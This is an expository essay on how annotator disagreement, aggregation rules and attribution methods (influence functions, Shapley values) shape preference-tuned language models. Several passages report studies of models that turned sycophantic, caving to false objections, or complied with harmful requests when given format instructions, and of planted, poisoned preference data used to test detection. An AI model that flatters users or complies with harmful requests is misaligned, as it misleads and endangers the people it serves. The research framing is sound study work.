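*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how rules for combining judgments change a language model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed 85.3% of the time, though this includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree".

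Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 44% higher among Black participants than White ones, and 27% higher among conservatives than liberals. These are differences in odds, so the paper's summary that men found the responses "18% less toxic" is too strong. People within each group also disagreed a good deal.

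Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven small models on ratings from one group at a time, with equal amounts of data from each. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The differences are small but consistent across models. They don't show that any group's ratings were better, because GPT-4o-mini may judge emotional awareness more like White or liberal participants do. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but that can't rule out this possibility.

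For the comparison of merging rules, the researchers built five training sets from the same toxicity ratings.

| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first conclusion seems right, but these numbers are weak evidence for the second. Keeping every rating provides about three times as much data as voting, which alone could explain its advantage. Averaging is a more revealing comparison because it leaves one rating per response, as voting does, yet performs nearly as well as keeping every rating. A strong objection can shift an average without changing the result of a vote. If two people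 strongly disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees, the vote gives "strongly disagree" and the rounded average gives "disagree". In a further experiment, reducing the five-point scale to two points weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198, which supports this explanation.

Using one random rater per response did slightly worse than voting, even though it gives every view its proportional share. This suggests that the main problem with voting is not that it silences the minority. Keeping only unanimous responses probably did poorly largely because it left too little data, as only about 15% of responses would have qualified.

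Lower toxicity is also a different goal from representation, because a model could become less toxic while ignoring everyone who disagreed with the majority. Testing whether minority preferences survived each rule would require asking the people who held them to rate the tuned models.

### How much of the disagreement is error

Two studies from June 2026 argue that rules for combining annotators' judgments discard legitimate ones. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on about half the posts. In 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Three labels allow three two-way disputes, so an even spread would put up to a third of disputed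 posts in this group, which makes the 42.6% less striking.

Their test of whether these disputes were errors is more informative. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. If careless reading caused the disputes, annotators who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. But in 58% of such pairs, both annotators highlighted more than half of the words that either one did, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. On average, the overlap was about as large as for pairs who chose the same label. So most of these annotators had probably noticed the same things but applied different thresholds. They may have had different values, or just understood the word "hateful" differently, which better instructions could fix. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate differing thresholds from noise.

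They also trained one classifier on the majority's labels, one on the share of annotators who chose each label, and one on each annotator's labels separately. All three matched the majority's label on about 80% of undisputed posts and 55–58% of disputed ones. Some drop is unavoidable by this measure, because a third of the annotators would also be counted as wrong on the disputed posts. The classifiers differed more in confidence. Training on majority labels made a classifier surer about posts on which people were divided. When it was wrong about a post on the hateful–offensive boundary, it was 71% confident on average, against 50% for the one trained on each annotator separately.

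In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts on local subjects such as religion and language. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged them, each free to call any number acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more people. Keeping only the most popular response would discard the others. For example, a merging rule might give the year of Malaysia's independence as 1957, when Malaya became independent, and drop 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia.

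The 79% could arise without several distinct viewpoints. Participants called 65% of all responses acceptable, and if each of those judgments had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of the prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, and that a forced choice hides this. Some of the twenty who prefer B might be content with A, so losing B would matter little to them. Others might find A unacceptable, and their comparisons would look identical.

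A strong argument supports the older view that disagreement is mostly noise. If all hundred annotators prefer A but choose the other answer by mistake one time in five, a model trained on every choice gives 20% of users an answer nobody wanted. A vote among three annotators cuts this to 10%, and the strictest rule in the table cuts it to 1.5%. Rechecking by Min and colleagues showed that errors are common.

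Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) found in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* that filtering training data can improve a model even on moral questions. They used three collections of texts that people had labelled with moral concerns such as harm, fairness or loyalty. One filter removed the texts that annotators disagreed about most, and another removed individual labels that did not match the labels on similar texts. Removing the mismatched labels improved classifiers on all three collections, while removing the same amount of data at random did not. Removing the disputed texts clearly helped on only one collection.

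The classifiers' task was to predict the majority's label, so this result doesn't show that the removed labels were errors. Mokhberian and colleagues also filtered the data before setting aside the test set, which gave the filtered classifiers an easier test. Both choices would make filtering look good even if every removed label had been sincere. One of their examples of a disputed text is a tweet welcoming the arrest of six police officers. They say its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police.

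A fairer experiment would leave the test set unfiltered and check predictions against each annotator's own labels. The classifier should get better at predicting even the dissenters' other labels if the filter removes errors, and worse if it removes their values. Developers could also have the same annotators label the items again a few weeks later, since slips should mostly disappear and values should mostly stay, or let annotators discuss the item. Munir and colleagues describe work on hate speech in conflict zones where disagreement reached 71%, and where local experts could resolve it by discussing context that the labels had missed. Disagreement that remains after clear instructions and a good discussion is probably about values.

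Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve that remaining variation as an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. Their position is stronger than that of Ali and colleagues, who defend keeping disagreement partly because it made models less toxic, a reason that would not hold wherever merging performed better. But Xu and colleagues' argument covers only legitimate variation, which they admit is hard to separate from error in practice. They also accept that some settings need a single decision, and point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions beside it. A developer could similarly train on merged labels but keep every annotator's choices on file, so that the records would at least show whose preferences the merging had overruled.

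## How attribution methods rank the preferences behind an output

Suppose the choices of the twenty have survived hiring and merging, and the finished model gives answer B to one user in five. A developer who wants less of B has to find the comparisons that taught the model to give it. Influence functions estimate how removing each comparison from the training data would change the model, without retraining it. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to spot outliers, so that they could fit a model to the bulk of the data, but in preference data an outlier can be a person with an unusual opinion.

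### Deriving the score

Let $\theta$ stand for all the adjustable numbers (parameters) in a reward model, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on comparison $i$, which is $-\ln\sigma$ of the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss. At that point the slopes of all the individual losses cancel:

$$\sum_i \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) = 0$$

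The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Now let one comparison, $k$, count slightly more than the others, with a weight of $1+\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The best fit moves to a new point $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$, where

$$\sum_i \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

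$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss over the dataset. It measures how sharply that loss rises when the parameters move away from the best fit. The more sharply it rises in the direction of comparison $k$'s gradient, the less that comparison shifts the parameters.

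A developer cares about behavior rather than parameters, so the last step translates one into the other. The developer picks a target set, a collection of comparisons that show the desired behavior, and calculates the model's loss $L_T$ on it. By the chain rule, the influence score of comparison $k$ is

$$I(k) = \frac{dL_T}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L_T(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta)$$

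A positive score means giving the comparison more weight would make the model worse on the target set, so the comparison counts as harmful. Deleting it corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$ and should change the target loss by about $-I(k)$. Min and colleagues applied this formula to reward models. They averaged the losses instead of adding them as we do here, which doesn't affect the ranking.

### Why dissenters come first

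With the hundred annotators, the only parameter is the reward gap $g$ between A and B. At the fitted gap of 1.386, the slopes of the individual losses are the familiar pulls, 0.8 for a choice of B and −0.2 for a choice of A. The slope of the total loss was $100\,\sigma(g) - 80$, and differentiating once more gives the Hessian, which is a single number here:

$$H = 100\,\sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g)) = 100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 16$$

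Removing one choice of B should therefore raise the gap by 0.8/16 = 0.05, and removing one choice of A should lower it by 0.2/16 = 0.0125. In this small example we can compare the estimates with the exact answers.

| Comparisons removed | Estimated change in the gap | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| one choice of B | +0.050 | +0.051 |
| one choice of A | −0.0125 | −0.0126 |
| ten choices of B | +0.50 | +0.69 |
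| all twenty choices of B | +1.00 | unlimited |

The estimates are accurate for single comparisons but poor for a whole group. If all twenty comparisons are removed, nothing limits the gap, so a fully trained model would never give B, but the estimated share of B answers is still 8%.

Suppose the target set is a single comparison in which A is preferred. Each choice of B then scores +0.01 and each choice of A scores −0.0025. As with the pulls, each dissenter's score is four times the size of a majority member's, while the two groups' totals are equal in size. A developer who sorts the comparisons from most to least harmful finds all twenty choices of B at the top.

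The factor of four comes entirely from the sizes of the two camps, and in a 95–5 split it would be 19. Someone from the eighty who clicked B by accident gets the same score as someone who believes in B.

A real reward model is more complicated. For a comparison to which the model gives probability $p_k$, the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_k = -(1-p_k)\,\nabla\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

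The factor $1-p_k$ is the 0.8 or 0.2 from the example. The rest is the direction in which the comparison pushes the parameters, and the score is large only if that direction matters for the target set. An unusual choice about casual pants may have no effect on answers about taxes. In the example, everyone compared the same two answers, so all the comparisons pushed the parameters along the same line.

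Large models can also memorize individual comparisons. If a model predicts one dissenter's choice with 99% confidence, the first factor is only 0.01, and that dissenter may no longer stand out. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a unique best fit, which is rarely true of a neural network. The factor of four is therefore a tendency that other effects can hide.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied here to give a score to each model rather than to each response. Huang and colleagues used influence scores to look for a small set of votes whose removal would change the leader, then recalculated the ranking without them.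 Removing two of the 57,477 votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first.

In both votes, that version had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such a loss is very unlikely under the formula, so its slope is close to the maximum of 1. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it classified both votes as atypical of what users prefer, but an atypical preference is not necessarily a mistake. Rankings are most fragile when the top scores are close. The ranking on MT-bench, which has carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was less fragile, and changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes.

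### Searching for bias that researchers planted

Min and colleagues used a reward model with 42 million adjustable parameters. Its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. They approximated the inverse using the gradients of individual comparisons, and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Computing and compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons took 11 hours, and computing the scores then took 92 seconds.

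Checking these scores against exact ones would take too much computation, so the researchers planted bad comparisons in a dataset and tested whether they could find them using the scores. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and reversed 6.56% of the recorded preferences to favor the longer response. In a second dataset of the same size, they reversed 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic response (the one that flattered or agreed with the user more). The target sets contained only comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response, or the less sycophantic one.

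The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen planted comparison ranks as more harmful than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while the best of the other scoring methods reached 0.616 and 0.585. Influence scores also beat GPT-4o, which read both responses and picked the more helpful one, though the margin for length was narrow.

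Sycophancy is harder to measure than length. Ratings from two language models had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, and the correlation between the two human raters was not much higher, at 0.62.

Planted comparisons were rare, so even with an AUC of 0.80, a developer acting on the ranking would remove mostly untouched ones. To catch 80% of the comparisons planted for length, the developer would also have to flag about a third of the others. Of the roughly 5,500 comparisons flagged, only one in seven would be planted. For sycophancy, the share would be about one in sixteen. Some of the untouched comparisons flagged may have been biased to begin with, and those would not be false alarms.

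The survey on real data, which found 47 mislabelled comparisons among the hundred most suspicious, had a counterpart for sycophancy.

| Comparisons checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ranked most harmful, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 ranked most harmful, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 at random, sycophancy | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, checked the comparisons without knowing which response the original annotator had preferred. A comparison counts as mislabelled if they preferred the other response. That isn't good evidence of an error, because careful people often disagree about such comparisons. In the random sample for sycophancy, the checkers contradicted the original annotator in 36% of the cases where they had a preference. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their own annotators about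 as often. So a good part of what the survey counts as mislabelling may be ordinary disagreement.

Min and colleagues print examples of preferences they consider mislabelled. In one, a user is locked out of a car, and the preferred answer recommends an app for getting a jump-start, while the rejected answer suggests calling roadside assistance. That choice is hard to defend. In another, a user says that "God bless" is still a good sentiment. The preferred answer agrees warmly and wishes the user continued blessings, while the rejected one is more detached. Min and colleagues consider this mislabelled because answers should be neutral, but a religious annotator could easily have sincerely preferred the warmer answer.

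### What the target set decides

The ranking can depend heavily on the target set. In a further experiment, Min and colleagues kept the same reward model and planted length bias but used a target set in which people had preferred the longer response. The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.202, so a planted comparison now had about an 80% chance of ranking as less harmful than an untouched one. They take this as a sign that the target set was poor because it failed to separate length from quality.

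But real annotators made the choices in both target sets. In the held-out data from which the researchers drew these sets, people preferred the longer response in 3,492 cases and the shorter one in 2,629, so the target set that worked best contained the less common kind of choice. There may be good reasons to want shorter answers, but a developer has to supply them, because the formula works equally well for either preference.

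The example with A and B behaves in the same way. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the target set prefers A. The slope of the average target loss is then $0.8 - q$, and the scores are

$$I(\text{choice of B}) = 0.05\,(q - 0.8), \qquad I(\text{choice of A}) = -0.0125\,(q - 0.8)$$

The twenty count as harmful if more than 80% of the target set prefers A, and the eighty do if less than 80% does. At exactly 80%, every score is zero. If the target set were drawn at random from the annotators, then on average neither group would count as harmful. The method singles out the twenty only if the developer chooses a target set that favors A more than the annotators did.

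Min and colleagues also switched the labels of the comparisons that ranked as most harmful and retrained the reward model. With 9.84% of the labels switched, its accuracy on choices of the shorter response rose from 50% to 64%, while its accuracy on choices of the longer response fell from 45% to 38%. They describe the loss as small relative to the gain, but there were more choices of the longer response, so accuracy over all the held-out choices rose only from 47% to 49%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so this is weak evidence that the switching improved the reward model.

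The source of the target examples matters as well as their quality. When Min and colleagues built a target set of short, helpful answers from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC dropped to 0.620. HelpSteer2 uses messier prompts from real ChatGPT users, and a newer model wrote its responses. The new target set had only 145 comparisons, but its size probably didn't cause the drop, because about 50 were enough when they came from the original dataset.

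A developer responding to a complaint may have only one bad answer to trace. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note that the target of attribution can be any measurable behavior that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. They warn that using a single example as the target tends to pick out training data that share its wording rather than its meaning. The search behind the coffee shop answer used a different method, but it also turned up comparisons about leggings and interviews. To avoid matching on wording, Kowal and colleagues measure influence on a pattern inside the model that represents a concept such as "evil", which the developer has to define.

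Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*, doubt that any target set deserves complete trust. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, they scored 5,000 comparisons by how much each should help on a target set of 3,000. They sorted the comparisons into thirds by score and continued training two small models on each third separately. Training on the lowest-scoring third made the models worse on 300 fresh comparisons, as expected. Training on the highest-scoring third helped at first, but then the loss on the fresh comparisons began to rise. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement.

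Zhang and colleagues explain that annotators are subjective, so the target set is only a rough guide to what people prefer, and the highest scores reflect its quirks. This explanation fits their data poorly, because the responses were scored by a language model, not people. Overfitting to a narrow set of examples would explain the result just as well. They also conclude that a comparison which helps one model can harm another. If so, an influence score depends on the model as well as the comparison, and a high score does not by itself show that the annotator judged badly.

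### Alice and Bob

Min and colleagues also wanted to use influence scores to teach annotators. They simulated an expert, Alice, who had time to judge only 432 pairs of responses, and a non-expert, Bob, who judged 8,218. Real people had already rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice and Bob both used these ratings and preferred the response with the higher weighted total, but their weights differed. Alice's were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, in that order, so she cared most about correctness and disliked wordiness. The researchers tried five versions of Bob, who agreed with Alice on 73% of pairs on average. One version used weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so he liked long and complex answers.

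They trained a reward model on Bob's choices, used Alice's as the target set, and marked the half of Bob's comparisons with the highest influence scores as probably wrong. An algorithm then looked for the weights that best separated the marked comparisons from the rest, and Bob adopted those weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, while two simpler ways of marking comparisons lowered it. As few as 50 of Alice's choices were enough for a good result.

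The marking was crude. Bob disagreed with Alice on only about 27% of pairs, so Alice would have made the same choice as Bob on at least 46% of the comparisons marked as wrong. The improvement came from the overall pattern of marks, and deleting the marked comparisons would have been much less accurate than adjusting the weights.

Bob applies his own priorities perfectly in this experiment, so each of his "wrong" choices is a sincere preference. Nothing in the simulation makes Alice's priorities better than his. The researchers took her weights from earlier work that had tuned them to do well on a benchmark for reward models. If they had swapped the roles, the same procedure should have taught Alice to like long answers. The experiment is good evidence that influence scores can detect a difference in values from a few dozen examples, but it assumes that Alice's values are the right ones.

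### Dividing credit among sources

An influence score describes what happens when one thing changes and everything else stays the same, which can be misleading when contributors overlap. If two groups supply the same preferences, removing either may change little, so neither seems responsible, even though removing both would change a lot. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, handles this by considering every possible combination of contributors:

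$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ contributors, $S$ is any subset that leaves out contributor $i$, and $v(S)$ measures how good the model is when trained only on data from $S$. The fraction is the weight given to each subset. Equivalently, if contributors join one at a time in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ joins. The contributors' values add up to the total change in $v$ from the untrained model to the final one.

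Suppose the eighty and the twenty are two contributors, and $v$ is the percentage of users who get answer A. Then $v$ is 50 for the base model, 100 after training on the eighty alone, 0 after training on the twenty alone, and 80 after training on everyone. The twenty lower $v$ by 50 points if they join first and by 20 if they join second, so their value is the average, −35. The eighty raise it by 50 points if they join first and by 80 if they join second, so their value is +65. The two values add up to +30, the change in $v$ from the base model to the model trained on everyone.

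With more contributors this soon becomes unaffordable. Nine sources have 511 possible combinations, each of which needs its own trained model. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found a way to do it with nine. They use DPO and related methods, where the best tuned model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor learned from the comparisons. If a developer trains on one source, takes the result as the reference model for the next source, and so on, each source contributes its own factor and the order makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

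$$\log \pi_S(y|x) = \log \pi_0(y|x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|x)\big] - c_S(x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\pi_i$ is the base model trained on source $i$ alone, and $\pi_S$ is the model trained on all the sources in $S$. The term $c_S(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response the model is most likely to give. The developer trains nine models, one per source, and gets the other 502 combinations by addition.

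The formula is exact only if every training run reaches its optimum. Tamine and colleagues tested it on four small models. The sums differed from models actually trained in sequence by at most twice the difference between two runs with different random seeds.

Training on sources in sequence also gives different results from training on them all at once, as developers normally do. Suppose two sources each contain the 80–20 split. If they are pooled, the reward gap stays at 1.386, and at β = 1 the model gives A 80% of the time. In sequence, the gaps add up to 2.77, and the model gives A 94% of the time. A minority spread evenly across the sources therefore looks weaker under the shortcut than it would be in a normally trained model. In practice the difference may be small. On their smallest model, Tamine and colleagues found that the two procedures favored different responses in only 1.3%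 to 3.0% of held-out pairs.

They then valued nine parts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, divided by the source of the prompts. For each prompt, they used every combination of sources to pick a favorite from the same 16 answers, and scored the picks with three reward models. Sources that contributed a lot according to one reward model usually did so according to the others, and several contributed almost nothing.

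That is reassuring for a developer who wants better answers in general, since all three reward models are meant to measure roughly that. We can infer little from it about more contested goals. Tamine and colleagues stress that a source's value is relative to the chosen measure, not a fixed property of the source. If the measure in the earlier example were the percentage of users who get B, the twenty would have a value of +35 and the eighty a value of −65.

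After settling on a goal, a developer still has to make choices that can change the result. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, focus on subsets too small to train a sensible model on. The Shapley value requires a score for these subsets too, but there is no agreed way to assign one. Suppose the developer decides that twenty comparisons are too few, and scores a model trained only on them as equal to the base model. The value of the twenty changes from −35 to −10, and that of the eighty from +65 to +40, even though the data and the final model are the same.

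On a credit dataset, Diehl and Wilson found that this kind of choice could change a typical data point's share of the attribution by about five times the average share. Across their datasets, between 2% and 5% of data points could move into or out of the lowest-valued tenth, which a developer might delete. They also proved that someone who wants to favor a particular group can often find the most favorable of several defensible measures with little extra computation. Their experiments used ordinary prediction tasks, not language models, so the effect sizes may not carry over. Deleting one item at a time, which influence scores approximate, avoids the problem with small subsets because it never uses them, but it still depends on the target set.

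*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* by Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) compares rankings of training examples under two measures of a classifier, its accuracy and its F1 score, which reflects how well it finds one particular class. On one dataset the two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.95. On a credit dataset the correlation was −0.47, so examples that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other.

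One measure discussed for language models blends helpfulness and harmlessness, with a weight $\nu$ on helpfulness that the developer sets. An example's Shapley value under this measure is the same weighted blend of its Shapley values for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a comparison is worth +3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, its value is $3\nu - 2(1-\nu)$, which is positive if the developer sets $\nu$ above 0.4 and negative if the developer sets it lower.

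### Comparison, annotator, group or source

The developer also has to decide what counts as a single cause, such as a group or one person. In the Shapley example, the majority of eighty had a larger total effect than the twenty dissenters, 65 points against 35. But each dissenter had a larger effect on average than each member of the majority, 1.75 points against 0.81.

Grouping the annotators into different sources can also change how much blame they get. Suppose the twenty had worked for two companies, ten at each, and the developer treats each company as a source. The same formula now gives each company a value of −21.5, so the twenty together get −43 instead of −35, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The total changes because the first dissenting source to arrive has a larger effect than the next, and with two such sources it is more likely that one arrives early.

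Grouping comparisons by annotator has a more useful effect, which is to show whether a minority preference is spread across all annotators or held consistently by a few. If each of the hundred annotators judges ten questions like the moral one, and 200 of the 1,000 choices are for B, then everyone may have picked B twice, or twenty people may have always picked B and eighty never. Ranking single comparisons gives the same list in both cases, with the 200 choices of B at the top.

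Adding up each annotator's scores distinguishes the two versions. In the first, everyone's total is zero, because two choices of B offset eight choices of A. In the second, the twenty consistent dissenters have by far the largest totals. This again requires records of who made each choice. A developer who wants to correct slips could use the totals to recognize the dissenters and leave their choices alone, while one who wants B gone could use the same totals to identify whose data to delete.

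## Which contributor gets called the cause

An attribution method can rank the comparisons for any behavior, so some will always rank highest, even if no small group of them taught the model the behavior. Testing whether a small group did requires removing the top-ranked comparisons, retraining, and checking whether the behavior goes away. Researchers have tried this several times, and for many behaviors the removal has little effect. Even where it works, the people who made the top-ranked choices are only one cause among several.

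### Whether a small responsible set exists

Goodfire had some success with the OLMo 2 data. The model had begun to comply with certain harmful requests, but only when they included an instruction about format, such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between compliant answers and refusals, then ranked the preference comparisons by how closely their preferred and rejected responses differed in the same way. The top-ranked comparisons involved harmful requests where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 comparisons and retraining gave the 63% reduction mentioned earlier, and switching their labels instead gave 78%.

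That is 8% of the dataset, or roughly what five of Anthropic's busiest annotators supplied in 2022. In this dataset, though, 20 language models had generated the data. Leaving out everything from the four worst models cut the behavior by 84%, more than removing the top-ranked comparisons did. It probably also removed more data, since over a third of the comparisons would have involved at least one of the four if all 20 models appeared equally often.

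Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same method on another behavior, and it failed. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected with replies such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterward. Removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 comparisons barely lowered the rate.

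Reading the comparisons would not have helped either. Only 11 involve a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give in to a false objection in any of those. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Taken individually, the comparisons seem to teach the model to resist users' false claims.

Blank and colleagues trace the behavior to the rule that a large model's answer was always labeled as better than a small model's. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to cave in to an objection. Across 15 models trained on data from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's rates of caving in correlated at 0.83 with the trained model's rate. Training on the original labels produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when every label was reversed. This fits the earlier calculation,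 in which such comparisons reflect how two models differ. Apparently the difference can include habits that no single pair of answers shows.

About 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset without reducing the effect. This can happen because, if nearly every comparison leans slightly the same way, almost any subset of them will too. In the example of the hundred annotators, deleting half of each camp leaves the reward gap at 1.386 because the gap depends on the camps' relative sizes, not on the number of annotators.

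In a 2026 post on data filtering, Rosser and Lee report a similar failure one stage earlier, when a model learns from example answers. They trained a version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviors, including leaning liberal, presenting both sides, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest and then retrained the model. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less.

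Rosser and Lee then trained the model on coding problems alone, and it still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Their best guess is that the model had already learned to imitate this kind of assistant in an earlier stage, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring it out. Their model only roughly imitated the real one, and about half of its answers were unusable, so the result may not carry over fully. The methods did work in another test. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into ordinary data, a language model acting as judge found 97% of them, and removing the examples it flagged eliminated the resulting misbehavior.

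When a search finds no concentrated cause, the cause may be spread out or the method may have missed it. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this by planting a cause. He trained a small model to answer one nonsense word with another by giving extra reward to some of its answers early in training. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded answers and retraining had lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had changed nothing. The cause was therefore real and concentrated, but attribution did not reliably find it.

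Nautiyal's methods picked out the right training steps over four times as often as chance, but so did ranking the steps by gradient size alone, which used no information about the behavior. When he tried to pick out individual answers, the results changed from run to run. For one model, the score was 0.624 on one sample of answers and 0.526 on the next, where 0.5 is chance. He used a single small model and reinforcement learning, so attribution for preference comparisons may be more stable. Still, a developer should repeat a search before acting on the result. The evidence that sycophancy has a diffuse cause is stronger than a failed search alone, because it also includes the results from the reversed labels and the random subsets.

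The answer varies even within one kind of experiment. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues gave a model a liking for an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model often picked up the liking. When the animal was a dog and the model was Qwen2.5-3B, the 30% of sequences that data attribution ranked highest passed on the whole effect. The same method worked less well for elephants, and on OLMo 3 7B it had almost no effect for any animal except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation.

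Refusal is the behavior that both Goodfire and Rosser and Lee changed by removing data, probably because a refusal is visible in a single response, so the examples that teach it look like the behavior. The moral question is similar. The twenty chose B directly over A, so we should expect a search for their comparisons to succeed. But a search for whoever made a model too agreeable, or gave it a political lean, may find nobody.

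### When no single choice makes the difference

Suppose the search leads to the twenty. Whether they caused the model to give answer B depends on what "cause" means, which lawyers and philosophers have debated at length. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews the main proposals. The most common legal test is the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. Removing a comparison and retraining is the same test, and an influence score estimates its result.

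If one of the twenty had never taken part, B's share would have been 19 out of 99, or 19.2%, instead of 20%. With the same random draw in the model's choice of answer, only 4% of the users who got B would have got A instead. So for any one user's answer B, each of the twenty usually fails the but-for test, but the twenty together always pass it, because without them the model would never give B.

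It can also happen that no contributor passes the but-for test. Suppose the developer tolerates B as long as no more than 10% of users get it. If any one of the twenty had chosen A, the share would have been 19%, still above the limit, so none of them is a but-for cause of the excess. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. The but-for test gives the absurd result that neither is a cause.

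*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) makes the same criticism of common ways of explaining a model's individual decisions, which use but-for reasoning and therefore miss cases where several causes were each sufficient. The problem probably grows with the amount of training data. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) found that as the training sets of image generators grew, the generated images depended less on any single training item, until some images could not be attributed to any.

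One remedy is the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which the legal scholars Hart and Honoré first described and Richard Wright developed. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of things that actually happened and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that event. In a pool of a hundred, any eleven choices of B push B's share above 10%, but ten do not. Each of the twenty choices of B belongs to such a set of eleven, so each is a cause.

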